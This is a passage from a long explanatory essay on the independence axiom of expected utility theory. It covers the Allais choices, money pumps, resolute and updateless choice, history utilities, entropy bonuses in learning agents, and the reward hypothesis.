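Other rank-dependent rules are harder to rule out. Cumulative prospect theory (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) uses rank-dependent weights for gains. With its usual g, it fails because it predicts an Allais effect at all 20 combinations. But g could have another shape. At p = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a reverse Allais effect requires only that g rise more between 3% and 10% than between 93% and 100%, whereas the usual g does the opposite.

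McGranaghan and colleagues propose a rule called "upside potential", in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of the winnings. The rule is a form of quadratic utility, and it produces all three of the observed patterns, which are the common-ratio effect, the reverse Allais effect and the taste for mixtures. This makes quadratic utility the most promising family at present, but the support is weak because they proposed the rule in response to the same data it explains. The rule also may not hold for everyone. The most common individual pattern matched the average one but made up only 15% of observations, and they estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences between people's preferences, while the rest is noise.

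## Whether reason requires independence

In the usual defence of independence, an agent plans whether to take A or B if a coin lands heads. Someone who violates the axiom may let what they would get on tails affect that plan. But if the coin lands heads, they face a choice between only A and B, and may no longer want the option they planned to take. Much of the dispute about independence concerns what a rational agent does in that position.

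### Hammond's argument

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this defence into a theorem about decision trees. A decision tree is a diagram of successive choices and chance events, with outcomes at the tips of the branches. *On The Independence Axiom* reduces the argument to two conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: at each later point, the agent carries out the plan that they judged best at the start.
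- Forward-looking choice: at each point, the agent chooses only by what can still happen. The literature on decision trees calls this "consequentialism", but it is not the ethical theory of that name.

Suppose that an agent meets both conditions. They get C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise they choose between A and B. At the start, a plan to choose A amounts to the lottery pA + (1−p)C, and a plan to choose B amounts to pB + (1−p)C. Dynamic consistency implies that an agent who reaches the choice is willing to choose A if and only if they consider the first lottery at least as good as the second. Forward-looking choice implies that they choose as if C had never been possible, so they are willing to choose A if and only if A ≽ B. Therefore, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, which is the independence axiom.

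The probability p of reaching the choice has to be positive. If p were 0, both plans would amount to C, and on arrival the agent would have to be indifferent between any A and any B.

The argument also assumes, as the whole framework does, that the agent ranks plans by their final probabilities alone.

Hammond's full theorem covers every finite decision tree and yields completeness, transitivity and independence. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, shows that independence and the ordering of options depend on different requirements on choice over time, so one can reject the case for independence and still accept the case for a complete ranking. Hammond's theorem does not yield continuity, which he must assume separately. An agent with a strict list of priorities can therefore carry out every plan they make.

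Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, compares violations of independence to a mistake described by the statistician Leonard Savage, who had noticed that his own preferences in Allais's example broke the axiom. Savage imagined a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems small. The man then realizes that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The man had let the price of the car, which both options share, affect his choice about the radio.

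### A plan the agent will not carry out

The rank-dependent agent with g(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million faces this conflict. Suppose they have a 0.89 probability of getting $1 million. Otherwise, they choose between $1 million and R, the gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

At the start, a plan to take the million amounts to Allais's option A, which has a value of 1, and a plan to take R amounts to option B, which has a value of 0.9901. So the agent plans to take the million. If they reach the choice, the 89% branch has been ruled out. The million still has a value of 1, but R now has a value of 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so a forward-looking agent takes R.

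The reversal happens because the agent squares the probabilities. At the start, R's 10% chance of $5 million adds only 0.01, and its 1% risk of nothing subtracts 0.0199. On arrival, the 10/11 chance of $5 million adds about 0.83, and the 1/11 risk of nothing subtracts about 0.17. The gain has grown about 83-fold, but the loss has grown only about ninefold.

Other people who make the Allais choices face the same problem. If the 89% branch gives nothing instead of $1 million, the two plans amount to options C and D, and an Allais chooser plans to take R. But on arrival the choice is still between $1 million and R. A forward-looking Allais chooser who strictly prefers either one will therefore break the plan made in one of the two cases. The rank-dependent agent here breaks the plan made when the 89% branch gives $1 million.

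### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose that, before the chance event, someone offers to remove R from the tree for a small fee that lowers the utility of $1 million by 0.005. With R gone, the agent is sure to get the million minus the fee. What they do depends on how they plan.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best without asking whether they will stick to it. They turn down the offer, intending to take the million, and then take R if they reach the choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do at the last choice and works backwards from there, a method called backward induction. They foresee that they would take R, so they pay the fee. A resolute chooser turns down the offer and takes the million as planned.

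| Chooser | Pays the fee? | Choice on arrival | Value at the start of what they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | No | R | 0.9901 |
| Sophisticated | Yes | None left | 0.995 |
| Resolute | No | $1 million | 1 |

The sophisticated chooser would accept any fee that lowers their utility by less than 0.0099. For the same reason, they would pay to make the choice before the chance event instead of after it. Free information can therefore make them worse off by their own standards. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities avoids this problem because they plan to take R and then take it.

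*On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps, because they never depart from a plan they expected to carry out. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that they are not immune on the usual definition of a money pump, because they pay for the sure million when they could have had it for free by turning down the offer and then R. The author accepted the correction.

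*Money-Pump Arguments* uses a tree of this form as its main argument for independence. Gustafsson accepts that paying the fee is sensible given the agent's preferences, but faults the preferences themselves. The agent ranks lotteries by the same rule throughout, whereas the desires of a smoker who pays to keep cigarettes out of the house change over time. This difference weakens the reply that the agent, like the smoker, just lacks a way to bind their future self.

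Some violations of independence involve a tie. Suppose A ≻ B, but the agent is indifferent between their mixtures with C. Let A⁻ be a slightly worse version of A that the agent still prefers to B. The agent then prefers B's mixture with C to A⁻'s mixture with C, so the same pump works. This step assumes transitivity and a weak form of dominance.

Gustafsson also has a pump for the Allais choices that works whatever the agent prefers between R and the million. The agent starts with a ticket that gives option B if a fair coin lands heads and option C if it lands tails. After the flip, someone will offer to swap B for A, or C for D, for a small fee. An Allais chooser accepts either offer. But an even chance of A or D is the same lottery as an even chance of B or C, with a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing. So the agent can foresee paying a fee for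 a swap that leaves their overall chances unchanged. They would rather pay a smaller fee at the start to prevent the offers.

These are true money pumps, unlike Gustafsson's argument for continuity. But they work only against agents who are forward-looking.

### Letting unrealised branches count

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent evaluates the whole tree once, picks the best plan and carries it out, even when a step looks bad on its own. If the rank-dependent agent in the tree above does this, nobody can exploit it. As *On The Independence Axiom* points out, Hammond's argument shows that the two conditions together imply independence, but not that an agent needs independence to avoid exploitation.

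In 1989, Mark Machina attacked forward-looking choice more directly. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) recounts his argument that this condition is a form of independence applied over time. Someone who thinks the value of one branch depends on the others has already rejected independence, and has no reason to accept it just because chance has ruled some branches out. In Machina's view, an agent has "consumed" the risks they bore along the way, so those risks still matter to their choice.

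On arrival, Machina's agent therefore compares 0.11($1 million) + 0.89($1 million) with 0.11R + 0.89($1 million), rather than comparing the million with R alone. The values are still 1 and 0.9901, so the agent takes the million, as planned. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that plans and choices always coincide if later preferences take account of past risk in this way.

This view is most attractive in cases of fairness. Suppose a committee uses the product rule described earlier to award a scholarship to Ann or Ben, and a coin toss favours Ann. If the committee looks only forward, giving Ann the scholarship now has a value of 0, because Ben has no chance, while another toss has a value of ¼. So the committee keeps tossing and never awards the scholarship. A sensible committee stops after one toss because Ben has already had his chance.

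Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects all of them. If the rank-dependent agent arrives at the choice preferring R but takes the million anyway, they act against their own preference at that moment, even if the plan was a good one when they made it. If making the plan changed their preferences, so that they now want the million, they avoid the pump only by giving up the preferences that led to it, which does not defend those preferences. If making the plan instead left them unable to take R, the tree should not have shown R as available. A correct tree would list binding oneself as a separate option, which might have a downside.

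A resolute agent might instead care about keeping to plans or avoiding exploitation, either as a preference about their preferences or as part of what they want from an outcome. Gustafsson replies that a past decision is not in itself a reason to act, and that a lost opportunity to keep something for free is a sunk cost. On the mildest account, agents must follow a plan only as long as they do not prefer to abandon it, which does not help the agent here, who strictly prefers R.

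The first of these objections does not apply to Machina's agent, because on arrival they prefer the million and take it. Their preferences have not changed either, since they always concerned the whole gamble. *On The Independence Axiom* makes a similar reply to Gustafsson. The remaining disagreement is about whether someone can have a good reason to care about a branch that did not happen.

The scholarship committee has a reason to violate independence, though one could also say that "Ann wins after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Ann wins". A reason is harder to find in the Allais case. *On The Independence Axiom* suggests that someone with a large safety net can reasonably take more risk. But, as a commenter points out, Allais choosers do the opposite. They play safe when the shared branch gives $1 million and take the risk when it gives nothing. The shared million also isn't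 a safety net against losing R, since the agent never gets both.

Machina's approach also requires agents to remember which risks they have borne, and to know how far back to count, because past risks affect the value of present options. A forward-looking agent can forget the risks that came to nothing. Another commenter objects that resolute choice needs a moment at which the agent settles the plan. Although an example can start at such a moment, there is no obvious one in a person's life.

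### The shape of a gamble

Lara Buchak offers a reason to relax independence that does not depend on time. An agent may care about a gamble's worst outcome, its best outcome, or how widely its outcomes spread. Evaluating each outcome separately and then taking the average leaves out these features of the gamble as a whole. Buchak therefore allows people who agree on values and probabilities to have different risk functions.

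A comment on *On The Independence Axiom* describes an analogy from Lara Buchak's 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*. A gamble distributes good and bad outcomes over a person's possible future selves, much as a policy distributes them over different people. Many people would accept less total well-being in a society in exchange for more equality. Similarly, an agent with g(p) = p² who faces an even chance of two outcomes gives the worse one a weight of ¾ and the better one ¼.

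One weakness of the analogy is that the people harmed by a policy that benefits others are real and can complain, whereas when a gamble turns out well, there is no other self who lost out. A defender of independence can add that only one outcome will happen, so it is unclear how the others could make it better or worse. But Buchak does not need to claim that they do, because the agent has to choose before knowing which outcome will happen, and the question is how much weight to give each possibility at that point. The theorem does not settle this question, because it assumes independence.

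Choices over time are a more serious problem for Buchak, since the agent in the worked tree has one of her risk functions. The philosopher Brian Weatherson makes the case against her without using a fee or an exploiter. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, the 2026 sequel to *On The Independence Axiom*, describes his principle that, in problems with only one real choice, if it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching a certain point, it must be rational to do X on reaching it. Weatherson argues that Buchak's theory satisfies this principle only if her risk function is g(p) = p, which gives expected utility. He grants that violating the principle does not lead to a sure loss. Machina and McClennen would reject it, since the advance decision concerns a whole gamble and the later one only a part.

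### Agents that do not update

Scott Garrabrant gives another reason to reject forward-looking choice. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, he calls expected utility maximisation "a mistake". Every argument he knows for it assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently. He thinks a rational agent need not do this.

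An updateless agent chooses a policy, a rule assigning an action to each possible series of observations, by how good it is from a standpoint before any observation. They can still respond to what they observe, as long as the response is part of the policy. Unlike a resolute agent, they need not have made a plan beforehand, since they can ask after the fact which policy would have been best from that earlier standpoint.

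*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* illustrates this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you a prize, but only if you would have paid after tails. You see that the coin has landed tails. A forward-looking agent keeps the $100, because paying now gains them nothing. An updateless agent who values every dollar equally will pay if the prize is more than $100, because the policy of paying then makes money on average.

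Alice and Bob plan to go to Atlanta if Bob does not get the job, but favour Boston once they know that he has not got it. Updatelessness also removes this conflict between plan and choice, because an updateless couple still goes to Atlanta. They can see the plan as fair, since Alice gets her way in Atlanta because Bob had such a good chance of getting his in California.

But an agent can be updateless and still maximise expected utility. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* points out that such an agent may appear to violate independence in their individual actions, but satisfies it when choosing a policy. The agent who pays in counterfactual mugging is an example, because they compare the average payoffs of two policies.

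Updateless agents can score policies differently. With linear utility and g(p) = p², an updateless rank-dependent agent values the policy of paying at −100 + ¼(prize + 100), so it pays only if the prize is more than $300. If the prize is $250, it doesn't pay, but an updateless expected utility maximiser does.

Garrabrant's argument therefore undermines one case for independence but doesn't give a case against it. An agent who makes a single choice among policies has no later self to disagree with, so Hammond's argument and the money pumps no longer apply. Choosing between the two ways of scoring policies requires some other argument.

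Benja Fallenstein tried to justify independence in 2012. She imagined a perfect reasoner who chooses among complete plans, and compared independence to a rule about evidence. Suppose an experiment has two possible results. If one would make a plan more attractive to you than it is now, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the plan more attractive. This rule is plausible for someone who reevaluates the plan after seeing the result, but an updateless agent doesn't do that, so Garrabrant can reject the comparison.

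### Many independent bets

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that giving up independence matters less in practice than in theory. If an agent expects to face many independent bets whose risks have a fixed limit, their total becomes more predictable relative to its size as the number of bets grows. An agent who is not risk-loving should then treat each bet almost as if only its average mattered, as expected utility theory says.

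Take the rank-dependent agent with g(p) = p², who values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25 if utility equals the number of dollars. If the agent evaluates many such bets as a package, the value per bet rises towards the average of $50:

| Number of bets | Value of the package, per bet |
|---|---|
| 1 | $25 |
| 100 | about $47.20 |
| 10,000 | about $49.70 |

The agent would sell a single bet for $40, but would not sell the package of 100 for $4,000.

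The result depends on evaluating the bets together. Suppose the agent has played 99 of the bets and someone offers $40 for the last one. At the start, adding the last bet raised the value of the package by about $48.60, so the agent planned to keep it. But a forward-looking agent now values the one remaining bet at $25, and so sells it. A rank-dependent agent must therefore still choose between keeping to a plan and looking forward, despite Armstrong's argument.

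We can also learn little about rare large bets from many small ones. An agent who treats $100 coin flips almost like an expected utility maximiser may still make the Allais choices when millions are at stake. The argument does not apply to risks that tend to go wrong together either.

### Maximising long-run growth

*On The Independence Axiom* objects to Armstrong that gains and losses often multiply rather than add. Suppose someone can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth at even odds of gaining 50% of the stake or losing 40%. Staking everything raises their wealth by 5% per round on average. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the bettor typically loses 10% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 131 times the starting amount because a few outcomes are enormous, while median wealth is about 0.5% of the starting amount.

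The essay instead recommends maximising the long-run growth rate, following ergodicity economics, an approach that the physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators developed. In this example, the best strategy is to stake a quarter of one's wealth each round. One win and one loss then multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, a gain of 1.25% every two rounds.

According to the essay, someone who follows this approach violates independence but cannot be exploited, because they resolutely carry out a strategy for the whole series. Several commenters reply that this person is maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so its average change per round is the long-run growth rate. It is also an ordinary utility function, and anyone who maximises its expected value satisfies independence. They do not need to be resolute either, because if they recalculate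 the best stake after each round, they get a quarter every time, and their later choices never conflict with the plan.

The essay's reply is that the rule depends on the environment. It is logarithmic when gains and losses multiply and linear when they add up. The ranking of A and B could therefore depend on whether the bets in their shared branch multiply or add up. One critic replies that someone who maximises expected logarithmic wealth also treats additive bets almost linearly, as long as the bets are small compared with their wealth. Treating large bets linearly can lead to ruin, which conflicts with the aim of long-run growth.

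*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* now grants that growth-rate rules coincide with expected utility within any fixed environment. Across environments, however, such a rule may rank two distributions of final wealth differently depending on how the wealth arises. If the agent cares how it arises, the outcomes have to include that, and the example no longer shows a violation of independence. If the agent cares only about final wealth, they have no reason to change the ranking. Another commenter argues that the rule cannot compare bets that multiply wealth with bets that add to it, in which case the rule violates completeness instead.

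## When the outcome is a whole history

If an agent cares how a result comes about, we can include how it came about in the description of the outcome. The fullest description is a history, the complete sequence of the agent's observations and actions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows this because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. If there are finitely many possible histories and the agent's preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the axioms, the agent has a history utility. This function assigns a number to each history, and the agent ranks lotteries by its expected value. Many choices that seem to violate independence are consistent with a history utility.

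### The parent's coin toss

A parent has an old car to give to one of two children. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the younger child and giving it to the older one, but strictly prefers to toss a coin. As in the scholarship example, this preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either.

The conflict disappears if the toss is part of the outcome. There are then four histories, because either child may get the car with or without a toss. If the parent assigns a utility of 1 to both histories with a toss and 0 to both without one, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 1 and giving the car directly to either child has an expected utility of 0. This does not violate independence, because the toss is a lottery over the two histories with a toss, not a mixture of the two without one.

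After the first toss, the parent also has no reason to toss again, unlike the scholarship committee in the previous section. A second toss does not increase this history utility, so the parent hands over the car.

Benja Fallenstein, who defends independence, argues that such parents care about the procedure rather than the probabilities. Suppose the parent could instead ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better, and thinks either answer equally likely, so each child again has a 50% chance of the car. A parent who would still rather toss the coin cares about more than equal chances. This parent needs the finer description of outcomes even without assuming independence, because the framework already assumes that two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good.

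The Allais choices can be redescribed too. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.3, but let "nothing, after turning down a sure million" have a utility of −3. Option A is then worth 1 and B is worth 0.89 + 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.99, while C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.13. An expected utility maximiser with these utilities therefore chooses A and D.

### What a history leaves out

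A history contains what happened, but not the probabilities of what did not happen. Suppose the younger child gets the car if the coin lands heads, and the coin has heads on both sides. The history is the same as when a fair coin lands heads, so it has the same utility. A parent with the history utility above is therefore just as happy with the trick coin, unless the history includes something else that distinguishes the two cases, such as someone looking at both sides of the coin.

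If the history does include the odds, expected utility over histories can represent almost any attitude to risk. Suppose the agent always hears the exact odds of a gamble before learning the result. Let V be any rule from the section on preferences without independence, such as rank-dependent utility, and let every history that starts with the announcement of lottery L have utility V(L), whichever prize follows. The average over the possible prizes is then V(L), so an agent who maximises expected history utility ranks the announced gambles exactly as V does. This agent doesn't care which prize they win once they have heard the odds. We can correct this by adding to each history's utility the prize's ordinary utility minus the gamble's average ordinary utility. This difference averages to zero, so the ranking stays the same.

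This doesn't work when the agent randomises without leaving a record. Suppose an agent uses an internal random process to choose between opening a left door and a right door, and the history shows only which door it opens. The expected history utility is then an average of the utilities of the two histories, so it cannot exceed both. If the agent strictly prefers randomising to opening either door for certain, its preferences violate independence and no history utility represents them.

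More generally, if there are finitely many histories, following a randomised policy is equivalent to picking a deterministic policy at random at the start and then following it. The value of the randomised policy is the average of the deterministic policies' values, weighted by their probabilities, so at least one deterministic policy is at least as good, and an agent with a utility function over histories and a full memory never needs to randomise.

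An agent without a memory may need to randomize. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) studies stationary policies, under which the probabilities of an agent's actions depend only on the present state. In one of its examples, the state never changes and the agent chooses among the same three actions forever. The history utility is 1 if each action occurs at least once and 0 otherwise. A deterministic stationary policy repeats one action forever, so it gets a utility of 0. A stationary policy that gives every action a positive probability will, with probability 1, eventually take all three and get a utility of 1.

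This agent strictly prefers to randomise but does not violate independence. Randomising afresh at every step is not a mixture of the three repetitive policies, because a mixture would pick one at the start and stick to it. The utility function rewards variety within a history. An agent with memory could achieve the same variety by taking the three actions in turn.

### Paying for unpredictability

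Designers of learning agents often add a bonus for unpredictable action, because it helps the agent explore. They usually measure unpredictability by entropy, which for actions with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action and 1 if it chooses evenly between two. Suppose both doors are worth 10 points and the agent gets one extra point per unit of entropy. Opening either door for certain is worth 10, but choosing evenly at random is worth 11. A history utility can't give this ranking, because if it values the doors equally, it gives any random choice between them that same value. Subramani and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a penalty on entropy, which makes every random choice worse than either door.

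*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, July 2026) argues that whether the entropy bonus violates the axiom depends on which lotteries the axiom covers. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, but takes every action sometimes. The probability of an action with value Q is proportional to e^(βQ), so a larger β favours the better actions more strongly. An agent that maximises its average value plus an entropy bonus acts exactly this way, and the weight of the bonus determines β. In the example with the doors, the probabilities are proportional to 2^Q. If the left door is worth 10 and the right one 9.5, the agent opens the left door about 59% of the time and values the choice at about 10.77, more than either door is worth.

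Pitis distinguishes between chance, which the environment imposes on the agent, and the agent's own choice. If independence covers both, the bonus violates it. Pitis therefore restricts the axiom to lotteries over deterministic plans, where something outside the agent selects the plan. If two doors are worth 10 each, independence applies to a coin flip that sends the agent through one of them, which is worth 10, but not to the agent's own random choice between them, which is worth 11. Pitis interprets the extra point as the value of being able to choose a door instead of having one imposed.

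Other axioms govern the agent's choices:

- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference in their values, not on which other actions are available.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the whole set of options would lose without it.
- Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the set of options worse.

Pitis proves that, for an agent with at least three actions, these axioms, expected utility for chance, and a form of dynamic consistency together imply Boltzmann rationality and an entropy bonus. Entropy is the only measure of unpredictability that satisfies these conditions.

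The theorem shows that an agent with an entropy bonus can treat chance consistently, but not that the bonus is compatible with the full independence axiom. Pitis acknowledges that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable in itself, and that much of the result depends on the second axiom, which is a strong assumption.

The value of choice leads to some odd preferences. The agent in the example would give up almost a full point to pass through a fork whose two branches lead to the same place. Near-copies of an action cause a similar problem. Pitis describes a language model that chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. A Boltzmann policy gives the paraphrases a total probability of 91%.

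Being able to choose is useful if the agent may learn something before it acts, and a history utility already accounts for this because the information leads to better histories. The entropy bonus, however, rewards randomness even when there is nothing to learn. Pitis shows that reducing the bonus's weight never lowers the average reward the agent actually receives, and may raise it.

### Every policy is optimal for some history utility

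Every policy, however foolish, maximizes expected utility for some utility function over whole histories. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the policy gives positive probability to each action taken, and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a history with utility 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. This proof works in every environment.

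If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise. If it randomises, other policies tie with it. For example, suppose it opens the left door 90% of the time and the right door 10% of the time. The construction assigns a utility of 1 to both doors, so opening the left door half the time, or always, is just as good. The utility function therefore doesn't explain why the policy opens the left door 90% of the time.

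Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that is 1 if the creature behaves exactly as it actually does. Similarly, an agent that pays to trade A for B, B for C and C for A may be maximising a utility function that ranks histories with exactly these trades above all others. The rank-dependent agent in the previous section, who paid a fee to remove an option, may have wanted to pay the fee.

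A money pump therefore works only if we already know some of the agent's preferences, such as that they would rather have $1 million without paying the fee than after paying it. The agent's behaviour cannot prove that they have these preferences. Even a complete policy, which specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, cannot prove that the agent violates the axioms.

A ranking of policies can prove one. Subramani and colleagues consider an agent that wants to take a certain action with a probability of at least 50%, and doesn't care how far above 50% the probability is. In terms of the doors, the agent prefers opening the left door for certain to opening the right door for certain, so a history utility would need

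u(left) > u(right).

The agent is also indifferent between opening the left door for certain and choosing evenly at random, so the utility would need

u(left) = ½u(left) + ½u(right).

This implies u(left) = u(right), which contradicts the first condition.

Such a ranking is hard to discover by watching the agent. If the agent chooses between two policies, that choice becomes part of a longer history, and the same construction makes the choice optimal. But a designer who writes down an objective for an agent specifies a ranking, and people can say how they rank their options.

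### Are the axioms empty?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in 2018 to criticise the common argument that an advanced AI will avoid being exploited, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will pursue goals in the worrying sense. Shah replied that the last step fails, because any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that the axioms alone exclude no behaviour and do not imply that an agent pursues goals. Grace notes that others had pointed out the underlying fact before Shah.

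Shah also asks what the theorem would imply in a world without uncertainty. An agent that could predict everything would need no probabilities, so independence and continuity would have almost no role. The agent would only need to rank outcomes consistently. It is hard to see how meeting that requirement could determine whether an AI system is dangerous.

The reply *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it leaves out an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. One way to restore a connection is to define outcomes more narrowly, such as by the state of the world at the end. The agent that trades in a circle then does lose money for nothing. But the theorem doesn't require outcomes to be defined this way, and final states leave out things that people reasonably care about, such as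 whether they got rich by theft.

Others reply that training supplies the restriction for AI systems. If training rewards an agent for results, it will tend to remove any preference for paying to end up back where it started. This is plausible, but it is a claim about training and doesn't follow from the axioms.

The constructed utility function, which is 1 for whatever the agent does, is also useless for prediction. It is as complicated as the agent's policy, and we can write it down only if we already know the policy. In the proof of the theorem, by contrast, a single number for Bangkok was enough to predict every choice between lotteries over three holidays.

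#### Everything the agent cares about

Fallenstein defends the axioms by arguing that agents may care about any feature of the world but do not care about every feature. Hardly anyone cares exactly how the atoms in the sun will be arranged tomorrow. She defines an outcome as all the information about the world that matters to the agent's ultimate values, and nothing else. The agent must be indifferent between two actions that give the same probabilities of these outcomes, and independence applies to lotteries over them. Someone who cares only about the money and makes the Allais choices therefore violates independence.

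Fallenstein tests this on a manager, Alice, who has decided to give Bob the same bonus as last year. Alice then hears of a project that would suit Bob perfectly. She can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him, but she gives him a larger bonus because she could have recommended him. An option that Alice rejects has changed her choice between two others. Fallenstein allows this if Alice cares about how the company has treated Bob, since how it has treated him is a fact about the world.

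Fallenstein does not allow preferences that depend on who is acting. Suppose two AI systems have the same preferences, but one controls the stock markets and the other controls all nuclear weapons. If each cares whether it could itself destroy the Earth, they want different things and may come into conflict. She also rejects steering the world towards a probability distribution instead of an outcome. That excludes the entropy bonus and a parent who values equal chances for their own sake.

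Only the agent knows what they care about, so someone accused of violating independence can always name another feature that makes two outcomes different. The philosopher James Dreier suggested in 1996 asking them whether they were treating the outcomes as different when they chose. If they say no, they have contradicted themselves. This test depends on honest and accurate answers.

#### Differences that may count

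The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because it would be cowardly to stay home when he could go to the mountains.

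Maurice's preferences look circular, but he can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Under Broome's rule, this defence works only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. Fairness can justify the parent's coin toss in the same way. But the agent that pays to trade in a circle has no good reason to value the trades themselves, so it violates the axioms.

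This gives the axioms content again, but they are no longer purely formal. To apply them, we first have to decide which preferences are reasonable, and people who disagree about that will disagree about who violates independence. Broome accepts this, and argues that people who think reason never forbids a preference cannot defend the axioms as real constraints.

Finer outcomes also make some preferences hard to interpret. The theorem's completeness axiom requires Maurice to rank staying at home after turning down Rome against staying at home after turning down the mountains. Nobody can offer him a choice between these two, because the choice would change what he had turned down. So his behaviour cannot reveal how he ranks them.

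### What a history utility cannot express

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to specify a learning agent's objective, based on which rankings of policies each can express. The most important comparison for the axioms is between functions of histories and functions of distributions over histories. A function of histories gives each history a number and averages the numbers. A function of distributions gives a number directly to the whole lottery over histories that a policy produces. Functions of distributions can express every objective that functions of histories can, since an average is one way to evaluate a lottery, but the reverse is not true.

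The difference is whether we average before or after applying a nonlinear function. Suppose the left door earns a reward of 1 and the right door earns 0, and let f(x) be 1 if x is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. If we apply f to the reward in each history and then average, we have a history utility, and the value of a policy is the probability that it opens the left door. If we average the rewards first and then apply f, we have the threshold preference, which no history utility can express, and the value is 1 for every policy that opens the left door at least half the time.

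Applying f before averaging is enough to express any history utility in a given environment. We can choose the rewards so that every history has a different total, just as different strings of digits give different numbers. Then f can assign each total the utility of its history. This requires f to depend on arbitrarily small differences between totals, which a real computer cannot represent.

At least for stationary policies, a function of the distribution over histories can also be written as a function of how often, on average, the agent makes each transition from one state to another by a given action. Later transitions count for less in these averages. The two forms are equivalent because two stationary policies with the same averages produce the same distribution over histories.

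This equivalence fails for an agent with a memory. Suppose it can open either door at every step, forever. It could choose a door at random once and always open that one, or choose at random again at each step. Each door has the same average frequency in both cases, but the histories are very different.

| Objective | Function of histories? | Function of distributions over histories? |
|---|---|---|
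| Take each of three actions at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Make a certain history as likely as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Give a certain history a probability of at least 50% | No | Yes |
| Earn a bonus, or avoid a penalty, for entropy | No | Yes |
| Make one action as likely as possible, and use a second action's probability only to break ties | No | No |
| Prefer one policy to another because of what it would do in situations that never arise | No | No |

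Geometric rationality is also a function of the distribution over histories, because it multiplies several expected utilities instead of taking the expectation of a single utility function. The tie-breaking objective violates continuity rather than independence. It can't be represented by assigning each policy a single number, for the same reason that no score could represent the priority on avoiding disaster. The last objective depends on more than the distribution over histories, because two policies can produce the same distribution and still differ in what they would do in other situations.

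Subramani and colleagues connect these results to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Suppose only finitely many histories are possible and an agent ranks policies by the lotteries over histories that the policies produce. If no history utility can express the ranking, then no extension of it to all lotteries over those histories satisfies both continuity and independence. They ask whether someone who accepts both axioms has much to gain from objectives that no history utility can express. Some objectives that depend on the whole history satisfy both axioms but cannot be expressed with the step-by-step rewards that most learning agents receive.

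## Rewards and best policies when an axiom fails

Designers of learning agents usually give the agent a reward after each step, rather than assigning a number to every possible history, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards. These rewards can express fewer goals than a utility function over histories, but they make planning much easier because the agent can often ignore the past. Most of this advantage remains without the continuity axiom, but it can disappear if independence is dropped.

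### From histories to rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of every goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the preferences for which it holds. Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories. If the ranking satisfies the four axioms, it has a history utility u, and we can then trivially define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. If the utility is 0 at the start, 3 after one step and 2 after two, the rewards are 3 and −1. But computing these rewards may require remembering the entire history.

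A fifth axiom removes this burden. Let an event t be one observation together with the action that follows it, and let t·A be the lottery in which t happens first and A determines the rest of the history. The axiom requires that every event t has a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1+γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1+γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1+γ(t))]A.

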